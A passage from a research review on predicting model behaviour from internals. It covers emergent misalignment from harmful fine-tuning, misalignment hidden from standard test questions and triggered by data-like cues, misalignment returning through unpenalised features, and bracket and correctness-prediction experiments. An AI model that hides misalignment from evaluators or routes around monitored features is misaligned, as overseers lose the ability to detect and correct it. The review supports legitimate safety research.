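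*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Harmful fine-tuning strengthened features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and steering with a single feature caused an aligned model to give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compared models fine-tuned separately on different harmful datasets and found that three of the five highest-ranked attention heads were in the same places in every model.

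Other internal signals have been less reliable. Earlier researchers had reported that the weights change direction sharply when misalignment begins. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, looked for such turns in Qwen2.5-14B. They measured the cosine of the angle between v_{t+5} − v_t and v_{t−5} − v_t, where v_t is the fine-tuned weights at step t. The cosine is −1 if training moves in a straight line and +1 if it reverses. The model became misaligned, and its weights made one sharp turn at about step 200, but turns did not consistently accompany changes in behaviour.

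### What the standard questions miss

Dubiński and colleagues showed that a model can rarely give misaligned answers to the standard questions but often give them when the system prompt changes. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations. At every mixture up to 90% insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the answers to the standard questions were misaligned. When a system prompt told the model to write its answers to the same questions as Python strings, 22.3% were misaligned at 20% insecure code and 25.0% at 90%.

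Models fine-tuned on data containing only 5% insecure code gave misaligned answers when the prompt resembled that data. This makes it more plausible that Wang and colleagues' toxic persona feature gave an early warning of misalignment, because the feature also rose at the 5% level. The two results come from different fine-tuned models, so they do not prove that the feature detected this hidden misalignment. The results also suggest that a behavioural test could have detected it if its prompts had resembled the training data.

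The cue is easy to guess when all the harmful examples are code, since a developer can copy their format into the test questions, but harder when harmful and harmless examples look alike. Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to "Hey I feel bored on a road trip", but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt mentioned a fishing trip instead. A developer who had not noticed that the poisonous recipes all contained fish would have no reason to ask about fishing.

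The same weakness affects attempts to repair a model. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their misaligned GPT-4o on secure code and found that misalignment almost disappeared within 35 training steps. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 harmless conversations. Those models also looked aligned on the standard questions but still gave misaligned answers to prompts with code-related cues.

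Rao and colleagues found that quick repairs can also be misleading when the good and bad training answers differ in length. Their misaligned model seemed to recover after training on 40 examples of good financial advice, and to stay aligned when they trained it on bad advice again, but the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When they made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and they could misalign the model again.

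### Concept ablation fine-tuning

Casademunt and colleagues (2025) tried to control what a model learns outside its fine-tuning data, in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*. Their method, CAFT, removes unwanted concepts during training, whereas SHIFT removes features from a classifier that has already learned to use them. CAFT has three steps:

1. Find directions in the model's activations that represent the unwanted concept. One version uses principal component analysis (PCA) and another uses an SAE. Someone has to identify which directions are unwanted.
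2. Choose the layers to edit. During fine-tuning, replace each activation a in those layers with a′ = a − v(v · a), where v is an unwanted direction of length 1.
3. Fine-tune on the original data, without adding, removing or relabelling any examples.

The edit is almost the same as P-ClArC's, but it sets the component along v to zero instead of to the average for clean examples. If training moved a further along v, a′ would stay the same and the later layers would receive the same input, so strengthening the concept there could not reduce the training loss.

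Gilligan-Lee and colleagues compare CAFT with ordinary fine-tuning on insecure code, using a coding model with 32 billion weights. A good method should lower the share of misaligned answers but keep the share of insecure code high, because writing insecure code is the task the model is fine-tuned to do. The table also includes their own method, GRASP.

| Method | Misaligned answers, general questions | Insecure code, held-out tasks |
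|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| CAFT with PCA | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| CAFT with an SAE | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| GRASP | 0.0% | 92.3% |

The original model wrote insecure code on 39.9% of the tasks. CAFT with PCA therefore removed most of the misalignment and kept about five-sixths of what the model had learned about the task, while CAFT with an SAE removed less than half of the misalignment. These figures leave out incoherent answers. When Gilligan-Lee and colleagues counted all answers, the misalignment rate for ordinary fine-tuning was 59.1%, so the measured rate depends heavily on whether incoherent answers are counted.

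CAFT has been less effective on other problems. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) tried it on models that retained strong traces of their fine-tuning topics, including some that had learned false facts. Removing five directions during fine-tuning weakened the traces only modestly.

GRASP avoids the need for someone to identify the unwanted direction. It first fine-tunes the model in the ordinary way and examines the change in each weight matrix, ΔW, which is roughly proportional to the sum of the pushes from all the training examples. If every example pushes towards the same persona while the task pushes in many directions, the largest single component of ΔW, written uvᵀ, should represent the persona. GRASP then discards this first model and starts again, removing that component from every later gradient g:

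g ← g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩ uvᵀ.

Unlike CAFT, this method leaves the persona's existing representation in place and only prevents training from increasing the model's reliance on it. It depends on the persona having a much stronger influence than the task. With a very simple task, the largest component might represent the task instead.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues also combined GRASP's automatically chosen direction with CAFT's way of removing it. On a small model trained on bad medical advice, this combination reduced misaligned answers from 2.7% to 1.3%, while GRASP reduced them to 0.5%. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on financial advice from Reddit, written mostly by right-leaning people. The probability of a right-leaning answer to unrelated political questions rose from 0.336 to 0.473. The combination lowered it to 0.459, and GRASP lowered it to 0.397. The automatically chosen direction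 worked poorly with CAFT's edit, but the original CAFT might do better with directions that a person had checked.

Neither method replaces the trial run. GRASP starts with an ordinary fine-tuned model, which the developer could question immediately. CAFT requires deciding which concepts are unwanted, and asking the broad questions is an easy way to find out whether there is a problem. Both methods become useful after a model fails the test, when the developer wants to keep the training data but avoid the side effect.

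### Features that predict and features that stop predicting

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, provide stronger evidence that internal features can predict misalignment across datasets. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on bad financial advice and used steps much like Wang and colleagues' to find 20 SAE features that caused misalignment. They then fine-tuned the original model again with a penalty on changes in those features. For features that rise with misalignment, the penalty is

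λ · Σ max(0, z − z_base)²,

averaged over the words of the training answers. Here z is a feature's strength in the model being trained, z_base is its strength in the original model, and λ sets the size of the penalty. If a feature's strength was 2 and rises to 5, it adds 9λ. If it falls to 1, it adds nothing. Features that fall with misalignment have the opposite penalty.

Without the penalty, about 40% of the answers to general test prompts were misaligned. A strong penalty reduced this to 2.8% but made 12% of the answers incoherent. Training only the layers up to the one with the penalty reduced misalignment by a similar amount with little extra incoherence.

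The researchers then penalised the same 20 features while fine-tuning on six other kinds of harmful data, including bad legal advice and code with security flaws. Misalignment fell by 93% on average, and performance on the harmful task itself fell by about 4%. The features that mattered after training on financial advice therefore also mattered after training on quite different data. Penalising random features was much less effective, so the reduction did not come simply from restricting the model.

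However, misalignment gradually returned when training continued for several passes through the data, even with a strong penalty. Ustaomeroglu and Qu traced it to the same layer by replacing the activations there with those of the original model, which removed the misalignment. They also found new features in that layer that could cause misalignment, and penalising these along with the first set kept it lower for longer. The model had probably learned to produce the same behaviour through features that the first penalty did not cover.

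This limits how developers can use persona features to detect misalignment. Ordinary fine-tuning does not discourage the model from using the toxic persona feature, so a rise in the feature's activation is a useful warning. Once training penalises a feature, its activation can stay low while the model becomes misaligned in another way. Developers who use the features to prevent misalignment can therefore no longer rely on them to detect it. They have to question the model instead, preferably with prompts that resemble the training data.

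## Predicting which rule a bracket-checking network has learned

Nobody can write down the exact rule that a misaligned language model follows, so it is hard to say how well a persona feature predicts its behaviour. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) studies a task where the candidate rules are short formulas. The researchers trained hundreds of small networks to judge strings of brackets and examined their internals on familiar strings. From this in-distribution (ID) data alone, they predicted in advance which rule each network would follow on unfamiliar strings.

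### Two rules that agree on every training string

The networks read a string of opening and closing brackets and answer True or False. Let o(j) and c(j) be the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first j symbols of a string of length n. The counting rule answers True if

o(n) = c(n).

The nesting rule answers True if, in addition,

o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j from 1 to n,

so that no bracket closes before another has opened to match it.

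Both rules accept `(()())`, which has three brackets of each kind and, read from left to right, never has more closing than opening brackets. The rules give different results for `())(`. The counting rule accepts it because it has two brackets of each kind, but the nesting rule rejects it because the first three symbols include two closing brackets and only one opening bracket.

Half of the training strings are properly nested and half have unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so both the nesting rule and the counting rule classify every training string correctly. The out-of-distribution (OOD) set contains 1,000 strings like `())(`, which have equal counts but are not properly nested. Li and colleagues score the networks by the nesting rule, so a network that rejects all 1,000 strings gets 100% and one that only counts brackets gets 0%.

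The networks are Transformers, like current language models, but the largest has only about 153,000 weights. The researchers trained networks with one, two or three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and three strengths of weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training. They trained each combination fifteen times with different starting weights and data orders, which gave 270 networks. All of them got at least 99% of held-out ID strings right, so the researchers could not tell from held-out accuracy which rule a network would follow.

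| Layers | Networks | OOD accuracy of 0% | OOD accuracy of 90% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 90 | 61 | 0 |
| Two | 90 | 0 | 15 |
| Three | 90 | 5 | 13 |

Li and colleagues found that the networks' OOD answers form clusters, and they take this as evidence that a network either follows a rule or does not. In the table, however, about two-thirds of the networks scored between the two extremes, and only three rejected every OOD string. Changing only the random starting weights or data order could move OOD accuracy by more than 90 percentage points.

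### Heads that track violations

An attention head gives each token (here, each bracket) a weight that determines how much information it takes from that token, and the weights add up to 1. The networks give their answer at a marker after the last bracket, so Li and colleagues looked at the attention a(j) from this marker to each earlier position j.

They call a token a violation token if o(j) < c(j), meaning that closing brackets are ahead at that point. A head favours violation tokens on a string if there is a threshold t > 0 such that

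a(j) ≥ t exactly when o(j) < c(j).

The head favours non-violation tokens if a(j) ≥ t exactly when o(j) ≥ c(j). Whether it favours violation or non-violation tokens, the head tracks violations on that string, because its attention completely separates the two kinds of token.

The table applies this definition to `()))((`, with invented attention weights for three heads. The rest of each head's attention goes to the markers at the start and end of the string.

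| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | ( | ) | ) | ) | ( | ( |
| o(j) − c(j) | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| Violation token | no | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Head A | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Head B | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| Head C | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

With a threshold of 0.2, head A favours violation tokens and head B favours non-violation tokens. Head C attends mostly to closing brackets. It attends more to position 2, a closing bracket that violates nothing, than to position 5, an opening bracket in the middle of a violation. No threshold separates the two kinds of token, so head C does not track violations.

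A head counts as hierarchical if it tracks violations on at least 80% of the strings that contain both kinds of token. Nearly all such heads were of two types. A violation-detecting head, like head A, consistently favours violation tokens. A sign-matching head favours whichever kind the last bracket belongs to. Every OOD string, including the example, ends with equal counts, so its last bracket is not a violation token and a sign-matching head would behave like head B. Of the networks with a hierarchical head on ID data, 81% had sign-matching heads, 9% had violation-detecting heads and 8% had both.

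Properly nested strings have no violation tokens, so the researchers could identify these heads only on ID strings with unequal counts. Because both rules reject those strings, the networks' answers don't show which rule they learned. But a network that only compares totals doesn't need to track where closing brackets have outnumbered opening ones, so a head that does this suggests that the network uses the brackets' order.

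The two bracket rules give the same answer on every familiar string, but a single string can contain both violation and non-violation tokens, which lets a researcher distinguish a head that tracks order from one that tracks symbols. The method therefore avoids the difficulty that Lee and colleagues illustrated with the doctor neuron, whose meaning researchers could not determine from familiar inputs.

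### How well the heads predicted the rule

Li and colleagues tested the prediction on the 180 networks with two or three layers. They predicted that a network had learned nesting if it had at least one hierarchical head on ID strings, and counted the prediction as correct if the network's OOD accuracy was above 50%. Precision, the share of these predictions that were correct, was 0.96. Recall, the share of nesting networks that the method identified, was 0.68. A hierarchical head is therefore much better evidence for nesting than the lack of one is against it. A network can check nesting with almost uniform attention, in which case the method finds no hierarchical head.

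The 50% cut-off is lenient, since a network that wrongly accepts 40% of the OOD strings still counts as following the nesting rule. A developer could therefore use the heads to predict which rule a network follows more often on these strings, but not to guarantee that it rejects badly nested strings.

Precision also has to be compared with what someone could guess from a network's hyperparameters, the settings its developers choose before training. For example, every one-layer network with weight decay learned to count, and every two-layer network with the strongest weight decay leaned towards nesting. The type of network was also informative. The researchers trained LSTMs too, an older design that reads one symbol at a time, and all of them scored above 60% on the OOD set.

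The heads' attention patterns helped predict the outcome where the settings did not determine it. Among the two- and three-layer networks, the settings left the outcome undetermined in five combinations of depth and weight decay. In each, the median OOD accuracy of networks without a hierarchical head was no higher than the bottom quartile of networks with one. Among three-layer networks with the weaker weight decay, the difference was statistically significant.

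### Turning statements into questions

The second experiment used 79 language models that turn English statements into questions. Each had six layers and about 19 million weights. The models differed essentially only in their random seeds, so hyperparameters could not explain the differences in their behavior.

To turn "The cat will chase the birds that can fly" into the question "Will the cat chase the birds that can fly?", a model has to move an auxiliary verb to the front. It could learn to move either the first auxiliary or the main clause's auxiliary, which are the same word in every training sentence. They are different words in "The cat that can swim will purr." Moving the first auxiliary gives "Can the cat that swim will purr?", while moving the main clause's auxiliary gives "Will the cat that can swim purr?" The models all had perfect in-distribution accuracy but differed on sentences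 like this one, where the two auxiliaries are different words.

Li and colleagues looked in each model's first three layers for an attention head that gave the main auxiliary more than 0.2 of its attention on at least 80% of in-distribution sentences, measured at the point where the model starts to write the question. Of the 79 models, 59 had such a head. Its presence predicted the main-clause rule with a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.85.

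These figures imply the following counts.

| | Favours the main-clause rule | Favours the first-auxiliary rule |
|---|---|---|
| Has the head | 45 | 14 |
| Lacks the head | 8 | 12 |

The head is informative, since 76% of the models with it favoured the main-clause rule, compared with 40% of those without it. But a forecaster who used it would have predicted the rule correctly for 57 models, versus 53 for one who always predicted the main-clause rule.

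The doctor-neuron problem also arises here. In every in-distribution sentence, the main auxiliary is also the first auxiliary, so a head that attends to it could be responding to its role or its position. Li and colleagues call such a head a main-auxiliary detector, but its behavior on in-distribution sentences is not enough to justify that name. This ambiguity may partly explain why the prediction was less precise than with brackets.

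### A heuristic that appears only on unfamiliar strings

Some of the bracket networks followed neither the counting nor the nesting rule on OOD strings. When Li and colleagues grouped the networks by their answers to these strings, 18 formed a separate cluster with almost identical answers. These networks accepted strings that began with an opening bracket and rejected the rest. About 55% of the OOD strings begin with a closing bracket, so the networks scored about 55%, which on its own could be mistaken for guessing.

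The networks could not have been using this heuristic on the ID data, where all 18 got at least 99% of strings right. The heuristic accepts all the properly nested strings but also half of those with unequal counts, so it would get only 75% right.

Li and colleagues suggest that a network might learn the heuristic early in training, when it is a quick improvement on guessing, and later learn a better rule that overrides it on familiar strings without removing it. On unfamiliar strings, the better rule may no longer override it. Two observations support this. All 18 networks had one layer and no weight decay, which tends to remove unneeded circuits. Many other one-layer networks also appeared to use the heuristic on OOD strings for a time before they settled on counting. Networks with two or three layers passed through similar OOD accuracies during training, but their individual answers at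 the saved checkpoints did not match the heuristic.

The leftover circuit is still a hypothesis, inferred from when and where the behaviour occurs, but the heuristic is well established by behavioural evidence. The researchers designed the OOD set to separate counting from nesting, and the pattern of answers revealed a third possibility they had not planned for. A developer who recorded only the average score would have missed it.

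### Heads that predict nesting but work against it

To test whether the hierarchical heads cause networks to follow the nesting rule, Li and colleagues made every head in a network spread its attention equally over all earlier tokens, and left everything else unchanged. OOD accuracy fell in networks with violation-detecting heads, as expected if those heads help apply the nesting rule, but rose in networks with sign-matching heads. Although networks with sign-matching heads were more likely to follow the nesting rule, their attention patterns seemed to interfere with it. Ablating one head at a time had weaker effects in the same directions.

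Sign-matching heads are unlikely to be leftovers like the first-symbol heuristic, because they were more common in networks trained with weight decay. Li and colleagues suggest they are either a side effect of learning to check nesting or a mechanism that malfunctions on out-of-distribution strings.

However, this result depends on how the researchers classified the heads. For this comparison, they used each head's attention on OOD strings. When they instead used attention on ID strings, as they had for the advance prediction, ablation tended to lower OOD accuracy for both types. The two classifications differ because some heads behave differently on ID and OOD strings. Only 77% of the heads that were hierarchical on ID strings were also hierarchical on OOD strings, and some sign-matching heads became violation-detecting.

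The heads used for the advance prediction therefore do not, as a group, suppress nesting. Prediction and cause clearly conflict only for heads that a researcher can identify after the OOD strings are available. They conflict there because the presence of a hierarchical head on OOD strings also predicted nesting, with a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.53.

A rise in OOD accuracy is also a little hard to interpret. The right answer for every OOD string is False, so a network that rejects more of them scores higher, whether or not it applies the nesting rule better. But the ablated networks did not simply reject everything, because they should accept half of the ID strings, and their ID accuracy fell by only 0.5 percentage points on average.

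Given that small drop, a researcher who tested only ID strings would have concluded that the attention patterns hardly mattered, although removing them had large effects on OOD strings. Across the networks, the effects of ablation on ID and OOD accuracy correlated at only 0.24. Li and colleagues suspect that networks have backup circuits that compensate for the damage on familiar strings but are less reliable on unfamiliar ones. Methods such as SHIFT, which select features to inspect by estimating their effects on familiar data, could also miss features that have little effect on that data but matter after a distribution shift. Simplified models of bracket-matching networks can likewise agree with the original networks on familiar strings but not on others.

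In the question-forming models, removing the heads that attend to the main auxiliary changed out-of-distribution accuracy by less than one percentage point on average and did not change in-distribution accuracy. Those heads were somewhat predictive of the rule a model had learned, but they seemed neither to support nor to suppress it.

### Whether a prediction needs a causal explanation

Li and colleagues defend such predictions by appealing to instrumentalism, the view in philosophy of science that the purpose of a theory is to predict what people observe, which it can do whether or not the entities it describes are real. Realists, by contrast, hold that the entities in a successful theory, such as quarks, really exist. For an instrumentalist, an attention pattern is worth knowing if it predicts a network's behaviour, even if the network does not use that pattern to produce the behaviour.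 Kaufmann, Li and colleagues had already argued in *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation* (2024), using an earlier version of the bracket experiment, that causal intervention is not the only basis for explaining what a model does.

This is reasonable for prediction, because a signal can predict an event without causing it, as a barometer predicts storms. It also conflicts with part of Lee and colleagues' assessment. They graded attention maps as failing on prediction, but attention patterns in the bracket networks predicted OOD behaviour with few false alarms.

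But such a correlation is only as reliable as the set of networks it was measured on. Li and colleagues could confirm that hierarchical heads correlate with nesting because they had trained hundreds of networks and knew how each one behaved on OOD strings. This took about 25 hours on one modern GPU. Developers of large language models cannot train hundreds of copies, and Li and colleagues expect individual heads to have less distinct roles in larger models.

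The correlation may also fail when the training method changes, as Ustaomeroglu and Qu found when they penalised features that predicted misalignment. There is even less reason to expect the correlation to last if the feature plays no part in producing the behaviour. Some evidence from language models suggests that the causal role matters. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) reports that features with a distinctive causal role were the most robust predictors of whether an answer was right. A developer who wants to repair a network rather than predict its behaviour needs to know the cause in any case.

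Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that methods which match internal representations to states such as beliefs and desires are too fragile, and that interpretability should start from behaviour rather than internals. They are criticising claims about the minds of language models, and the bracket experiment involves no such claims. Li and colleagues also use behaviour to judge interpretations.

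The same standard has been harder to meet in large language models. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, collected unexpected behaviours of language models, edited the prompts to find their causes, and asked AI agents to predict the results of the edits. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations did no better than agents that only read the transcript. The experiment tested edited prompts rather than a whole new distribution, but it compared predictions from internals with predictions from behaviour alone, which is the comparison an instrumentalist should care about most.

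The bracket networks' behaviour is very easy to test directly. The OOD set used to check the predictions is itself a stress test, and running a small network on 1,000 short strings takes almost no time. This gives the share of badly nested strings that the network accepts, which is more precise than anything the heads provide. The attention patterns also didn't suggest a rule that nobody had thought of. The definition of a violation token comes straight from the formula for nesting, so anyone who knew enough to look for a hierarchical head could also have tested the network on `())(`. Attention patterns would have a clear advantage if researchers could recognise a rule in them without knowing it beforehand, but Li and colleagues expect such structure to be harder to identify outside artificial tasks.

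## Predicting whether a language model's answer is right

Researchers can easily count a bracket network's errors because a short formula gives the right answer for any string of brackets. But language models often give answers that nobody has checked, and developers would like to know which ones to trust. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with about eight billion weights, would answer a given prompt correctly, without using the right answer.

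This is a run-time prediction because it uses the model's activations on the new prompt. The researchers start with a "verified set" of prompts whose answers they have checked. They classify a new prompt as ID or OOD by comparing it with this set, regardless of what text Llama saw in training. They assume that a model that reliably solves a kind of problem uses the same procedure each time. If it does not use that procedure on a new prompt, its answer is more likely to be wrong.

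### A price check as a causal model

One of their tasks comes from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), in which Wu, Geiger and colleagues asked Alpaca, an earlier model with seven billion weights, to say yes only if an item's price was between two amounts. With amounts of $1.30 and $8.55, the right answer is yes for $3.50 and no for $9.50.

A high-level causal model is a short description of the steps a network might take from input to answer, with a named variable for each step. For a price x, a lower bound a and an upper bound b, one such model is

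L = (x > a), U = (x < b), answer = yes if L and U are both true.

Another compares the price's distance from the midpoint with half the width of the range, and answers yes if

|x − (a + b)/2| ≤ (b − a)/2.

Both models answer every question correctly, so correct answers can't show which one Alpaca uses. An interchange intervention can help distinguish them. It is a form of activation patching that moves the value of one variable from a source input to a base input. The table shows what the first model predicts when the value of U comes from another input.

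| Input | Range | Price | L | U | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.30 to 8.55 | 9.50 | true | false | no |
| Source | 2.00 to 7.00 | 3.50 | true | true | yes |
| Base with U from the source | 1.30 to 8.55 | 9.50 | true | true | yes |

The researcher then takes the part of the source's activation that seems to represent U and copies it into the network while the network processes the base. If the network now answers yes to a price of 9.50, the result supports the first model.

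Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds the part to copy. It looks for a few directions in the activations, which form the columns of a matrix R, and makes the edit

h′ = h_base + RRᵀ(h_source − h_base).

This changes the base activation only along those directions. Suppose the base activation is (4, 1), the source is (2, 5) and the only direction is (0.6, 0.8). The source is 2 units further along this direction, so the edited activation is (4, 1) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (5.2, 2.6). DAS keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the directions so that as many interventions as possible produce the answer that the high-level model predicts.

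Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of interventions that produce the predicted answer. Wu and colleagues searched many places in Alpaca and found a maximum IIA of 0.86 for the model with both bound checks and 0.70 for the midpoint model. Random directions scored about 0.5 and 0.6. Alpaca answered only 85% of the questions correctly, which normally limits how high the IIA can be.

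DAS is flexible enough to find misleading patterns. In a network with random weights, Wu and colleagues found directions with an IIA of up to 0.69, but the IIA fell to zero when they changed the prompts. Alpaca's directions still worked after this kind of change. The directions for the lower-bound check were learned on prompts with a range of 5.49 to 8.49 dollars, and they had an IIA of 0.95 on prompts with a range of 2.51 to 5.51 dollars.

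### Two predictors based on the mechanism

Huang and colleagues used DAS to find the important variables in Llama, training it on pairs of ID prompts that Llama had answered correctly. Their first predictor, counterfactual simulation, then has four steps:

1. Run Llama on the test prompt and save the part of the activation that represents the variable.
2. Insert that part into k prompts from the verified set, one at a time.
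3. Use the high-level model to work out how Llama should now answer each of them.
4. Calculate the share of answers that match.

The score for a test prompt x is

f(x) = (1/k) Σ 1[ŷ_i = y_i],

where ŷ_i is Llama's answer to verified prompt i after the intervention, y_i is the expected answer, and 1[·] is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Suppose Llama answers yes to a test question about a price. The researcher inserts its U into ten verified prompts where the price was too high. If Llama computed U = true clearly, nearly all ten answers should change from no to yes. If nine change, the score is 0.9, and if only five change, it is 0.5.

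Another version uses the probabilities of the expected words instead of counting matches. For the price task, the researchers check the lower bound L and the upper bound U separately. They noticed that Llama may skip the check against U when the price is already below L.

Value probing, the second predictor, avoids the extra interventions. A linear classifier learns to read the variable's value from the directions that DAS found, using only verified prompts. If p_i(x) is the probability it gives to value i, the score is

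f(x) = max_i p_i(x).

A prompt with probabilities of 0.97 for true and 0.03 for false scores 0.97, while one with 0.55 and 0.45 scores 0.55.

Value probing measures how clearly the variable takes one of its known values, but not whether that value is right. If Llama clearly but wrongly represents 9.50 as below 8.55, the score will be high. Counterfactual simulation has the same weakness when the researcher infers the variable's value from Llama's answer. A model can also give a wrong answer while using its usual procedure. Wu and colleagues found an IIA of 0.71 on questions that Alpaca got wrong and 0.88 on those it got right, and suggest that it used the same mechanism for both.

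### Confidence scores, probes and AUC-ROC

The simplest alternative is the model's confidence, calculated from the probabilities of the tokens it writes:

confidence = (1/n) Σ log c_i,

where c_i is the probability of token i. A two-token answer with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 scores (−0.11 − 0.92)/2 = −0.51, and an answer with two certain tokens scores 0. Huang and colleagues calculated confidence over either the first tokens of the output or only the tokens that state the answer. They also tried two temperatures, a setting that makes the probabilities more or less even.

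The other alternative is a correctness probe, a linear probe that predicts whether the answer will be right. It is trained on both right and wrong answers, whereas counterfactual simulation and value probing need only right ones, which is an advantage when errors are rare. The researchers trained correctness probes on the activations at the last token of the prompt, on the variables that DAS had found, and on "background" activations that do not represent those variables.

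They compared the predictors by AUC-ROC, the AUC measure used for the pneumonia models. It is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of right answers accepted against the share of wrong answers accepted as the cut-off changes. This area equals the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer scores higher. If three right answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.3, the right answer scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

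A warning is less useful when errors are rare, even if the AUC is the same. The test sets contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Suppose a cut-off flags 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. In those sets, 80% of the flagged answers would be wrong. But if the model is right 96% of the time, 1,000 answers contain 40 errors. The cut-off would flag 32 of them along with 192 right answers, so only 14% of the flagged answers would be wrong.

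### Ten changes to the prompts

Huang and colleagues made two changes to each of five tasks. The percentages are Llama's accuracy.

- Prices (96%): Llama decides whether a price is within a range. The researchers changed the currency symbol (91%) or added typos and abbreviations (80%).
- Names (98%): Llama reads about two people, one of whom the text names twice, and gives the other name. The researchers used the names of Chinese poets, written in Chinese (83%), or turned the prompt into a story with a question (71%).
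- Cities (90%): Llama completes a record with a city's country. The researchers translated the field labels (86%) or gave two example cities from the same country, Suriname (78% in one part of the paper and 72% in another).
- MMLU (65%): Llama answers multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. The researchers renamed the options Alfa, Bravo, Charlie and Delta (60%) or added the option "E. The correct answer is A" (55%).
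- Harry Potter (97%): Llama must pretend not to know the books when asked where a passage comes from. The researchers used longer passages (96%) or reworded the request (92%).

For the last task, an answer is right if it follows the instruction to withhold what Llama knows. Huang and colleagues' poster illustrates a change to MMLU's option labels with an algebra question whose answer is 4. Llama chose the right option when it was labeled B, but chose "Delta. 6" when the options had new labels.

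Counterfactual simulation performed best in eight of the ten settings. Huang and colleagues report an average gain in AUC of 13.84% over earlier methods. The table gives the AUC for seven of the settings. The confidence column shows the highest score from any version of the measure, which favors confidence because a developer would have to choose a version beforehand.

| Setting | Confidence | Probe on last prompt token | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
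|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, new currency symbol | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.777 | 0.856 |
| Names, written in Chinese | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.611 | 0.997 |
| Cities, translated labels | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.691 | 0.939 |
| Cities, examples from Suriname | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.652 | 0.931 |
| MMLU, misleading option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.774 | 0.810 |
| Harry Potter, longer passages | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.846 | 0.860 |
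| Harry Potter, reworded request | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.649 | 0.772 |

On the Chinese names, counterfactual simulation ranked right answers above wrong ones almost perfectly, while confidence in the first tokens scored 0.767. Its lead was small in some other tests. For the reworded Harry Potter request, the lead was 0.033, which was within the variation between the three data samples.

On longer passages, the winning score of 0.931 came from confidence in the answer tokens. Confidence in the first tokens scored at most 0.626, although it had done slightly better on the ID prompts. When the researchers reworded the request, confidence in the first tokens did better, scoring 0.739 against 0.491 for the answer tokens. A developer could easily have chosen the wrong version in both cases.

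Value probing was much less successful. Its AUC averaged 0.745 over all ten settings, compared with 0.767 for the best version of confidence in each setting and 0.723 for first-token confidence at the standard temperature. The evidence that these predictors improve on confidence scores therefore comes mainly from counterfactual simulation.

On in-distribution prompts, counterfactual simulation had no general advantage. It led on names and cities, but the probe on the last prompt token did better for prices (0.955 to 0.907) and Harry Potter (0.940 to 0.919), and confidence did slightly better for MMLU. A developer who compared the methods only on familiar prompts might therefore choose one that does worse on unfamiliar ones.

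### Whether the causal variables explain the advantage

Counterfactual simulation differs from a probe both in which activations it uses and in how it uses them. Comparing the two correctness probes isolates the effect of the activations, because both probes are the same kind of classifier. For MMLU and Harry Potter, the causal variable is at the last prompt token, so the two probes use almost the same information and score almost the same. In the six settings for prices, names and cities, probes on the causal variables averaged 0.809 and probes on the last prompt token averaged 0.697.

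This supports Huang and colleagues' view that features which help to produce an answer are more reliable under a distribution shift. However, Kaufmann and colleagues argued from the bracket networks that an attention pattern can also predict OOD behaviour without causing it. There was an exception here too, when the researchers rewrote the name task as a story and the probe on background activations scored higher (0.749) than the probe on the causal variable (0.665).

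The size of the shift also matters. Huang and colleagues chose changes that noticeably lowered Llama's accuracy. In another experiment, on cities, they changed only which country the two examples came from. The table compares counterfactual simulation with first-token confidence at the higher temperature.

| Country of the examples | Llama's accuracy | Confidence | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
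| Vietnam | 89% | 0.933 | 0.932 |
| China | 88% | 0.902 | 0.916 |
| Italy | 87% | 0.911 | 0.929 |
| India | 85% | 0.911 | 0.928 |
| Zimbabwe | 82% | 0.898 | 0.947 |
| Panama | 78% | 0.792 | 0.934 |
| Suriname | 72% | 0.739 | 0.931 |

Confidence was about as good when accuracy stayed close to its original 90%, but much worse for Panama and Suriname. The average gain over the ten settings therefore applies to changes that hurt the model, which are the ones developers most need to be warned about. The gain would probably be smaller for a random sample of changes.

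### What a developer has to know and pay

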